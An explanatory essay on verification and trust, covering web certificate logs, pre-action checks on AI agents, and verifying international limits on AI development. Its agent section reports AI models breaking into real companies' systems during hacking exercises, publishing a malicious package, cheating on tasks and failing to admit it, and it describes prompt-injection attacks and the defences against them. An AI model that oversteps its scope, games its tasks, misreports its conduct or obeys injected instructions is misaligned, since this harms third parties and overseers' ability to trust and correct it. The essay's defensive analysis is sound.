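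A larger change may come in 2027. Signatures that resist future quantum computers are much bigger than today's, and sending several with every web page would slow browsing. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes *Merkle Tree Certificates*, in which an authority signs one root for a batch of sites and each site sends the browser a short proof like the one above. An authority could not issue a certificate without putting it in a public tree, so the browser would no longer depend on a log's promise to publish it later. Google plans to start the first public trees in early 2027 and to admit more authorities from the third quarter. It is also exploring ways to publish evidence that an applicant controlled a domain, so that outsiders could repeat the authority's check.

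### When checking first is worth the cost

Certificate authorities could check more before they sign a certificate. For example, they could have a person review every request.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Cost of the delay to each applicant | $50 |
| *p* | Chance that the applicant is an impostor | 0.01 |
| *f* | Share of honest applicants wrongly refused | 0.02 |
| *V* | Value lost by each wrongful refusal | $1,000 |
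| *m* | Share of impostors the review misses | 0.1 |
| *r* | Damage an impostor does per day | $10,000 |
| *T* | Days until somebody discovers the impostor | varies |

Without the review, the expected damage per applicant is *prT*. With it, only the impostors it misses do damage, which comes to *pmrT*, but every applicant waits and some honest ones lose their certificates. Checking first is therefore cheaper when

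*w* + (1 − *p*)*fV* < *p*(1 − *m*)*rT*.

The left side is $50 + 0.99 × 0.02 × $1,000, or about $70. The right side is $90 for each day that an impostor goes undiscovered. The review therefore prevents $2,700 of damage if discovery takes 30 days, but only $3.75 if it takes one hour. The damage prevented equals the cost of the review when discovery takes about 19 hours.

Different numbers can easily change the answer. Impostors are surely far rarer than 1 in 100 among real applicants, and at one in a million the review would prevent less than a dollar of damage even over 30 days. This helps to explain why authorities use a quick automatic check of who controls the domain and rely on the logs for the rest. The formula also leaves out the cost of watching the logs, and Cloudflare's experience shows that *T* can be very long if nobody watches them.

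A later check can lower *p* by discouraging cheats who expect to be caught and have something to lose, like the random canister openings at Votkinsk. If public logs cut the chance of an impostor to 1 in 1,000, the review would have to prevent nearly eight days of damage, instead of 19 hours, to be worthwhile. Certificate authorities have much to lose because removal from the root stores can end their business. DigiNotar was bankrupt 23 days after the Google certificate became public. But the intruder lost nothing when DigiNotar failed. The threat of removal may make an authority more careful, though it didn't stop eMudhra from using the number 4 as a key.

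Irreversible harm strengthens the case for checking first. The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily and stops on discovery, but an attacker who has read an email still knows what it said after being discovered. If an impostor does a fixed amount of harm *H* at once, the right side increases by *p*(1 − *m*)*H*. With the numbers above, the review is worthwhile whenever *H* is more than about $7,800, even if discovery is instant. The harm to an Iranian dissident whose messages could lead to prison would be much greater. Because the review misses one impostor in ten, a potential victim with that much at stake also needs the later check.

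Checking a certificate after it is issued can still catch it before it does harm. DigiNotar's intruder created the Google certificate 25 days before its large-scale use began. If browsers had required public logging in 2011, Google could have seen the certificate on the first day and had it blocked before most of the victims encountered it. An attacker who knew about the logs would probably have used the certificate sooner, and could have read a lot of email in the first hour.

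## AI agents and checks before each action

A false web certificate can exist for weeks before anyone uses it, so people have time to find it. An *AI agent*, an AI model that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text, often gives people no such time. It can read an email and send a payment a few seconds later.

Neither slogan suits AI agents well. Under "trust but verify", somebody reads the agent's log afterwards, when it may already have taken hundreds of actions using its user's access to mail, files or money. Under "verify then trust", a company might test the agent first and rely on it if it passes. But an agent's behaviour depends on what it reads, and outsiders wrote much of that text. An agent that passed every test may later open a web page that a stranger designed to mislead it.

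The obvious remedy is to check each action just before the agent takes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this *action control*. Unlike access control, which restricts the data a program may reach, action control restricts what the program may do at the moment it acts.

Some of the harm from agents is permanent. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4 per cent) as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about an agent that worked properly, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

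### Four exercises that reached real companies

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' computers. All four happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the internet open.

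- Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public collection of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
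- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into strangers' systems. It stopped after recognizing a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after finding no way to abort its task.

Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognize the certificate authorities, which were genuine, and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and most email providers required a phone number, so it tried to find money to buy one. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

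Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they kept describing the internet as simulated. By September the company thought it had given that reasoning too much weight. When it showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written that the systems were real after about one in a hundred of its actions.

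### The assumptions that nobody tested

The exercises went wrong because people and models relied on several things that they could have checked.

| Assumption | What was true | A check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise had no internet access | Its machines could reach the internet | Try to open an outside website from every machine before starting |
| The fictional company existed only in the exercise | A real website used its name | Look the name up in the domain name system |
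| Anything the model could reach was part of the exercise | Unrelated companies were in reach | Compare each address with a list of permitted ones and block the rest |
| The target would stay available | It shut down after 24 hours | Test whether it responds, and end the exercise if it doesn't |
| A new PyPI package was safe to install | The package stole credentials | Install new packages only on a machine with no credentials to steal |
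| The first search of old records had found every incident | A fourth incident was in records it had missed | Repeat the search by a different method |

The first check alone would probably have prevented all four incidents, and it takes minutes. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, each thought the machines were isolated, and neither tested them. The last check took much more work. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 runs. After finding the fourth incident, it searched roughly 481 million records and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found nothing else as serious.

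The models also needed a way to stop. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the exercise was broken. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of the target disappearing.

Isolating the machines doesn't help if an agent needs the internet to do its job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British government test in which the testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and it took unauthorized actions there. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports that the agent faked identities to plant malware.

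Another incident shows how slow it can be to check an agent's actions afterwards. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Of Anthropic's victims, the two that the company managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either.

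### Why telling the agent is not enough

An owner can write the limits into the agent's instructions, which takes almost no effort and helps, but the effect can fade quickly. In Anthropic's experiments, researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

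Evidence that the target was real had even less effect. At one point, stronger evidence led the model to say the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how instructions affected cheating by 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Without a warning, the models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time, for example by searching the web for published solutions. A strict prompt that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the overall rate to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when warned.

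Asking the agent afterwards is also a poor check. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and called the cheating wrong in less than half of cases, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Every model the institute tested for cheating had cheated, at rates such as 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

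An agent may not follow an instruction, and its own account of its behavior doesn't verify that it did, because the agent controls that account. A check has to run outside the model, in a program that the model can't edit and whose result the model's arguments can't change.

### An authorized agent with a stranger's instructions

The agents in those exercises went too far in pursuing tasks that Anthropic had given them. An agent can also act on an outsider's instructions. In *prompt injection*, the outsider plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as if its user had written it. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable marking of which is which.

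In 2025 the security company Aim Security demonstrated an attack of this kind, called EchoLeak, on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could read the email, collect confidential material and send it out, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

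Checking the agent's identity does not help, since the right agent is making the request. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem on the shared supercomputers that scientists use. A researcher with access to three projects starts an agent to analyse data from one of them, and a file in that data contains hidden instructions. The agent has the researcher's valid credentials, so the system lets it open files from all three. It can then hide their contents in the encrypted messages that the network expects it to send to the company running its AI model. Li and colleagues say existing defences check "identity, but not intent". A zero trust gateway like the one in NIST's standard has the same weakness if it looks only at the user, the device and the permissions.

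The programmer Simon Willison's 2025 rule of thumb is that an agent is in danger of leaking secrets if it can read private data, read text from outsiders and send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities makes this kind of theft much harder, but an agent that handles a company's email needs all three.

Developers have trained their models to resist injected instructions, and the best models now usually do. The problem is still serious enough that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta worked with government researchers on *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a large public competition. Attackers can keep trying until an injection works. In a November 2026 contest to break the safeguards of 24 models, between 0.3 and 11.4 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. If attempts were independent,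 an attacker would have an even chance of success within about 6 tries against the weakest model and 231 against the strongest, a number that an automated attacker can easily make.

Filters that look for suspicious text have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. It seems safer to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and to limit what they can do.

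### Paying one invoice

Suppose a bakery's manager asks an agent to pay this month's flour bill. The supplier has emailed an invoice for $1,840. A fraudster has added white text on a white background to the file, claiming that the supplier's bank account has changed, giving a new one, and asking for copies of the bakery's other invoices.

An agent with access to the manager's mailbox and bank login might do all of this, and the manager might not find out until the end of the month. A design that verifies first would work roughly like this.

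1. **Narrow credentials.** The agent gets a credential for this job only. It can read the one invoice, the supplier list and the order records, and can request one payment of up to $2,500. It can't change the supplier list or send email, and the credential expires in an hour.
2. **A plan made before reading.** One model sees the manager's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that gets the invoice number and amount, looks up the supplier's account in the bakery's own list, and requests the payment.
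3. **A reader without tools.** A second model reads the invoice and fills in a form with two boxes, for the number and the amount. It has no tools and can't add steps to the plan.
4. **A check on each tool call.** Before the payment request goes out, an ordinary program checks that the account number came from the supplier list, that the amount matches the order, and that nobody has already paid this invoice.
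5. **Attestation.** The bakery's payment service asks for signed evidence, usually from hardware, that the machine is running the approved version of the checking program. An intruder who has replaced the program can't supply it.
6. **Human approval.** A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the manager has to approve any payment over $500. The screen shows the supplier, account and amount from the bakery's records, not the agent's summary of them.

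There is now no field for the fraudster's new account number, and the agent cannot send the other invoices. The hidden text could still make the reader report $2,480 instead of $1,840, but the program would hold the payment because the amount would not match the order.

The design still relies on the supplier list being correct. If the fraudster had already persuaded the bookkeeper by phone to change the account on that list, every automatic check would pass. The bakery should therefore confirm such changes by calling the supplier on a number it already had.

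### What the separation costs

Steps 2 to 4 follow CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and keeps track of these labels as the program runs. If the agent tries to email a document, the checker can use the labels to determine whether the recipient may see it.

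The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The model also processed and produced nearly three times as much text, so a task that normally costs 10 cents would cost nearly 30. For payments, I think the added security justifies the lower completion rate and higher cost.

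The proof covers only whether the agent's actions follow the written policies. If a hidden sentence in a hotel review makes the reading model describe a terrible hotel as excellent, the agent breaks no rule about tools. Somebody also has to write the policies, and strict ones will often interrupt the user.

The defence reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen, because they normally decide each click from what they see. Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write out every branch in advance, such as what to do if a login page appears. Their agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of the leading models without the defence. An attacker could still alter the screen to make the agent follow the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

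Li and colleagues monitored the agent's behaviour instead. Their system, AEGIS, lists the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data permitted for a task. A program on each computer records what the agent does and sends signed reports to a central checker, which can slow the agent down, suspend it or end its job. They call this *behavioural attestation*. Checking behaviour against the list alone detected 75 per cent of the attacks in their tests. Adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100 per cent, with no false alarms on the legitimate work they tried.

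These results are promising but limited, because Li and colleagues built only four kinds of attack, all of their own choosing. They acknowledge that attackers can disguise known patterns, so the last 25 points are the least dependable. AEGIS also reports at intervals, one second in the main tests, so it catches an agent just after it acts. In that second, a one-gigabit connection can send about 125 megabytes.

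Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, tried the reverse, using AI agents as the gatekeepers of a zero trust network. Several agents examine each request, and any agent responsible for identity, security keys or threats can veto it. The system decided correctly 95.0 per cent of the time, which would be impressive for questions that call for judgement but means about 50 wrong decisions in every 1,000 requests. An ordinary program is a better gatekeeper when someone can write down the rule for it to apply.

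### How much the need for checks varies

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of its safety tests in December 2026. One test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space on a shared computer, and deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using counts as cheating. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

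| Model | Maker | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A model's maker is a poor guide to its result, since Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. The smaller differences between models may be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A good result on this test is also weak evidence about other dangers, and Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers.

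How much to check a model depends on how much harm a cheat could do as well as on how often the model cheats. Suppose a check costs 50 cents per task and always works, and a cheat costs $20 to put right. Checking is then worthwhile for any model that cheats on more than 2.5 per cent of tasks, which includes Claude Fable 5.2 but not GPT-6.2 Astra. If a cheat could cause a permanent loss of $5,000, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, and every model in the table needs the check. These comparisons are rough, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to offer opportunities to cheat, and everyday work may offer fewer.

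### A friend or a service

People may rely on an agent for reasons unrelated to test results. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in his 2023 essay *AI and Trust* that people confuse two kinds of trust. We trust friends because we know their character and intentions. We trust a taxi driver or a bank we don't know because laws, reputations and technical safeguards make them likely to do the job. Schneier thinks people already mistake companies for friends, and that AI will make this worse because it talks like a person. An assistant that recommends a hotel in a warm, thoughtful tone may be doing so because the hotel paid the assistant's maker.

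In the terms used here, relying on an agent's friendly manner is faith, because the manner is no evidence of how the agent will behave. Schneier wants makers to disclose how they trained a system, what its biases and limits are, and whose interests it serves. He wants governments to require this by law, set safety standards, and impose penalties large enough that companies prefer to comply. Companies that hold people's private data would have to put those people's interests first, as doctors and lawyers do. The rules would apply to the people and companies behind an AI, not to the AI itself. He also wants publicly funded AI models that don't depend on profit.

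Schneier worries mainly about agents that serve their makers against their users. The 2026 incidents were different, because neither Anthropic nor anyone else wanted a stranger's database broken into, and a duty of loyalty to users would not have prevented it. His case for safety rules and penalties applies better to these incidents. The people harmed were not customers and had no contract that let them demand checks, so only the law could require those checks. A duty to report incidents promptly would also have helped the Australian government.

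### When people approve everything

The most common objection to human approval is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of requests. Most of these were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but frequent requests can wear people down, as they did the Uber contractor.

The remedy is to ask for approval less often. Suppose a company's agent makes 200 payments a day, and a manager who has to approve them all catches only 30 per cent of the false ones. Now suppose the manager reviews only the ten riskiest, such as payments to new accounts, and catches 90 per cent of the false ones among them. Even if those ten include only 80 per cent of the false payments, the manager stops 72 per cent of all false payments. Hard limits on what an agent can access also help. In 2025 Anthropic found that confining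 its coding agent to certain folders and websites cut approval requests by 84 per cent.

A second AI model could answer the routine requests, but it should not be the only safeguard. Anthropic found that the model that does this in its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in depth.

### Work that no rule can judge

Much of the work people want to give agents, such as replying to an angry customer, has no answer that a program can check. A company can still check, before the reply is sent, that it goes only to that customer, contains nobody else's data and offers a refund of no more than $50. These checks limit the damage from a bad reply but don't improve the reply itself.

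The company has to rely on the agent's replies first and check their quality later, usually by having a person read a random sample. This is reasonable if a bad reply can be put right with an apology. It is much less reasonable for medical advice or a decision to dismiss someone. In those cases, a person should decide before the agent acts, even though that removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

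### Tests that do not predict behaviour

Testing a model thoroughly before release takes far less work than checking each action, but it can miss serious problems. Anthropic says its tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. It has since added one, but the next unexpected failure will probably involve some other combination of conditions.

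A single good result can also mislead. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that its newest model, the research model, had stopped when it recognized a real company. When Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays.

Agents can also be influenced by other agents' cheating, which a test of one agent by itself would miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

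Tests remain useful for rejecting bad models. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody should give any of the three unsupervised internet access and an order to hack something. But the 30 per cent figure does not predict how often the newer models would do harm in real work, partly because they did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

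An owner can start an agent with narrow permissions and widen them as its record grows, as employers do with new staff. But the record is evidence only about one version of the model doing one kind of work, and the maker may replace that version within months.

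## Agreements to limit AI development

A company that uses an AI agent can put a checking program between the agent and the bank because it controls both the program and the agent's credentials. A government checking whether a foreign laboratory is keeping a promise to limit its AI has no such control. The political scientist Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, points out that "verification" means something different in each case. Computer scientists usually mean asking a system they control what it has been doing. In an agreement between rivals, somebody else runs the system and wants to convince the verifier that it has some property. The verifier faces all the usual technical difficulties and must also allow for the possibility that the operator is lying.

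Trager also explains why this kind of checking is still needed even with research into safer AI. Competing developers trade safety against performance, for example by testing for less time to release sooner. If somebody finds a way to make AI safer at every level of performance, each developer may use up the gain by going faster, because it expects the others to do the same. Developers who could confirm that their rivals were holding back would have less reason to speed up.

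### What there is to check

Most proposals concentrate on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that are hard to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rules would ideally ban dangerous AI specifically, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule, so computing power serves as a substitute. The paper suggests setting aside computers too small for a large training run, such as home PCs, and then checking how people use the rest.

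*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four claims that a state or company would have to prove.

1. It trained its declared models, and produced their outputs, in the way it says.
2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require.
3. The declared work accounts for all the computing in its known data centres.
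4. It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A party that wanted to cheat would probably choose the violation that inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false training record but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the party could hide a data centre and face only a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

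| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing a company or state has | Smuggled chips are missing from the records |
| Power meters and similar sensors | How hard the chips worked, and for how long | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Devices that copy data passing between chips | What the chips were working on | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
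| Records from security features inside the chips | The fullest account of what the chips did | The chip's supplier may have built in a flaw |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations of any kind | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Undeclared sites | Finding a data centre doesn't show what it is doing |

Interviews and whistleblower schemes could start soonest because they need no new technology. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could evade the hardware methods until researchers made substantial progress on them.

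Even counting chips is difficult. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not known of it, and that a senator pressed him on whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg. An international register of chips would depend on sales records like Nvidia's.

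### A false declaration, step by step

Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, in which inspectors check that the declared work is real and that it accounts for everything the chips did. They design it for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The example below is on that scale, but its other numbers are illustrative.

Suppose an agreement requires companies to declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. A company has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Running continuously for 100 days, the chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

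1. **Declaration.** The company declares one run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and describes its model, code and training data. The run should take 58 days. The company says the chips will be idle for the other 42.
2. **Count.** Inspectors count the chips and seal the cabinets so that nobody can add or swap any.
3. **Records.** The company saves the model's state at 10,000 points during training. Each time, it immediately gives the inspectors a hash, the kind of short fingerprint that certificate logs use, so it can't rewrite the record later.
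4. **Re-running.** The inspectors pick 50 of the 10,000 stretches at random and repeat them on 100 chips that both sides guard. This takes about a month. If the company secretly used forbidden data in 5 per cent of the stretches, there is a 92 per cent chance that the inspectors will pick at least one of them and get a result that doesn't match.
5. **Adding up.** The data centre draws 10 megawatts when the chips are working and 3 when they are idle, so the declared schedule should use about 16,900 megawatt-hours. The inspectors' meters show 22,300.

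The extra electricity would power the chips for 32 more days of work. That is enough time for 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company may have done a second run that it should have declared.

The company could reply that its declared run went badly and took 90 days. Each chip would then have performed about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is slow but believable. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficient a given run should be, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Timing the 50 repeated stretches would help, although 10,000 chips lose more time waiting for one another than 100 do.

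The meters also become less useful as data centres grow. With a 5 per cent margin of error, the company in the example could hide about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. A company with 100,000 chips could hide 1.7 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so inspectors would need better meters, a higher threshold or another kind of evidence. None of these would reveal a run in an undeclared data centre.

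### Three inspections or seven

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspections would work, among other things. Inspections were necessary because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake.

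If the instruments had recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year and five had been secret tests, three random inspections would have had a 20 per cent chance of including at least one test, and seven would have had a 42 per cent chance. With only one test, the chances would have been 4 and 10 per cent. Inspectors could have done better by going to the most suspicious places, but neither three nor seven inspections would have guaranteed finding a test.

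Each extra inspection would also have given the visitors another opportunity to spy. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. President Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few. Khrushchev complained to an American visitor that he had persuaded his government to accept three because he believed this would satisfy Washington.

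The two countries never closed the gap. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, but it did not ban underground tests. Both countries went on to carry out hundreds of underground tests, and a treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996.

### What the nuclear record suggests for AI

Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons specialist, thinks people who work on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification, which he distinguishes in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon (Panda, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. Under arms control treaties, states check one another's compliance with limits they have negotiated. They sometimes do this with inspectors at a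 factory gate, as under the 1987 missile treaty, and sometimes entirely from a distance. For AI, an IAEA-style inspector might check whether a company is using a data centre as it claims, while an arms control inspector might check whether China and the United States are both keeping to a shared limit.

Panda and McKeon see verification partly as a way to stop governments from planning for the worst. They also warn that definitions are tedious but critical. In the example above, a company might train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, stop for six months, then train the same model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ more. Negotiators would have to decide whether that counts as one run above the threshold or two below it.

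They think domestic and international politics were the main obstacle to nuclear verification. Better technology would not have been enough in 1963 unless it had also changed what the Senate and the Soviet leadership would accept. But technology and politics can't be separated completely, because an instrument that reliably distinguished nuclear tests from earthquakes would have removed much of the need for inspections.

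Daley examines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Both could continue developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. The agreement makes sense if neither expects a short lead to last. If the leading country thinks it can gain a permanent advantage, it has little reason to give warning, and verification can't create a shared interest in doing so.

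Daley worries most that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Suppose China uses AI to analyse American power records and becomes much better at spotting secret training runs. The same analysis may reveal how American companies train their models. The United States might then supply less detailed records, which would leave China more uncertain. Chinese opponents of the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand more access.

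### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Nuclear scientists have worked on this secrecy problem for decades. Inspectors would like to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring what is inside it, but the measurements could reveal how to build one. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published the best-known solution, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, in Nature in 2014. A *zero-knowledge* proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

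They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. Suppose each cup contains 30. She secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in both, so he learns that the cups matched but not how many marbles they held.

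If the cups held 30 and 40, Alice could put 70 in one bucket and 60 in the other and hope that Bob paired them the way she wanted. She would succeed half the time. Otherwise Bob would find totals of 90 and 110. Over ten tests, her chance of avoiding detection every time would be 1 in 1,024.

For warheads, the marbles are neutrons.

1. The inspectors obtain a warhead they have good reason to think is real, perhaps by choosing one at random from a missile on duty. This is the *template*.
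2. The host prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors. It secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If the host expects 1,200 neutrons to reach a certain detector and the total is 5,000, it loads 3,800.
3. The inspectors decide which set to use for the template and which for the warhead they are checking.
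4. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, and the inspectors read the totals.

If the objects match, every detector shows about 5,000 and the inspectors see a blank image. If a fake lets 1,500 neutrons through to that detector, it shows 5,300. Chance usually changes the total by only about 70, so inspectors can notice the difference of 300. The starting counts vary randomly in the same way as real counts, so inspectors can't learn anything about the design from these small variations either.

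In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed that a system of this kind could distinguish between different arrangements of small metal cubes. The method still relies on the template being genuine, because a host that supplied a fake template and a matching fake warhead would pass.

### Whether model weights can stay secret too

An AI model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so companies and governments guard them closely. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular output came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. These proofs take a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports needing up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which the model would complete in well under a second. Even a method a hundred times faster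 would be far too slow to cover everything a large data centre does, though inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample.

A guarded computer is probably more practical. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure. The company would load its model, the inspectors would run their tests, and only the results would leave the room. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes. If the cluster could send out only one kilobyte a day, stealing the weights that way would take more than five million years. But a valuable training method might fit on a page, so limiting the output protects the weights much better than it protects training methods.

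Both sides would also need to trust the cluster. The company would worry that it contained a hidden transmitter, as Soviet officials worried about what the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk might reveal, and the inspectors would worry that its chips were designed to give false results. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing scans of the chips with their published designs, but how to do this reliably is still a research problem.

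The warhead method also solves an easier problem, which is checking whether two objects are the same. For models, comparing hashes can do this with little computation. An AI agreement would more often be about what a model can do, so inspectors would have to rely on tests, which can miss dangerous behaviour. Destruction is also harder to verify for models than for missiles, because inspectors can watch a missile being sawn in half, but no way of deleting a model proves that no copy survives.

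### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to slow automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and may one day need a way to do it together.

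Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. It proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei called this the key step in making promises verifiable and compared the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal without waiting for its competitors.

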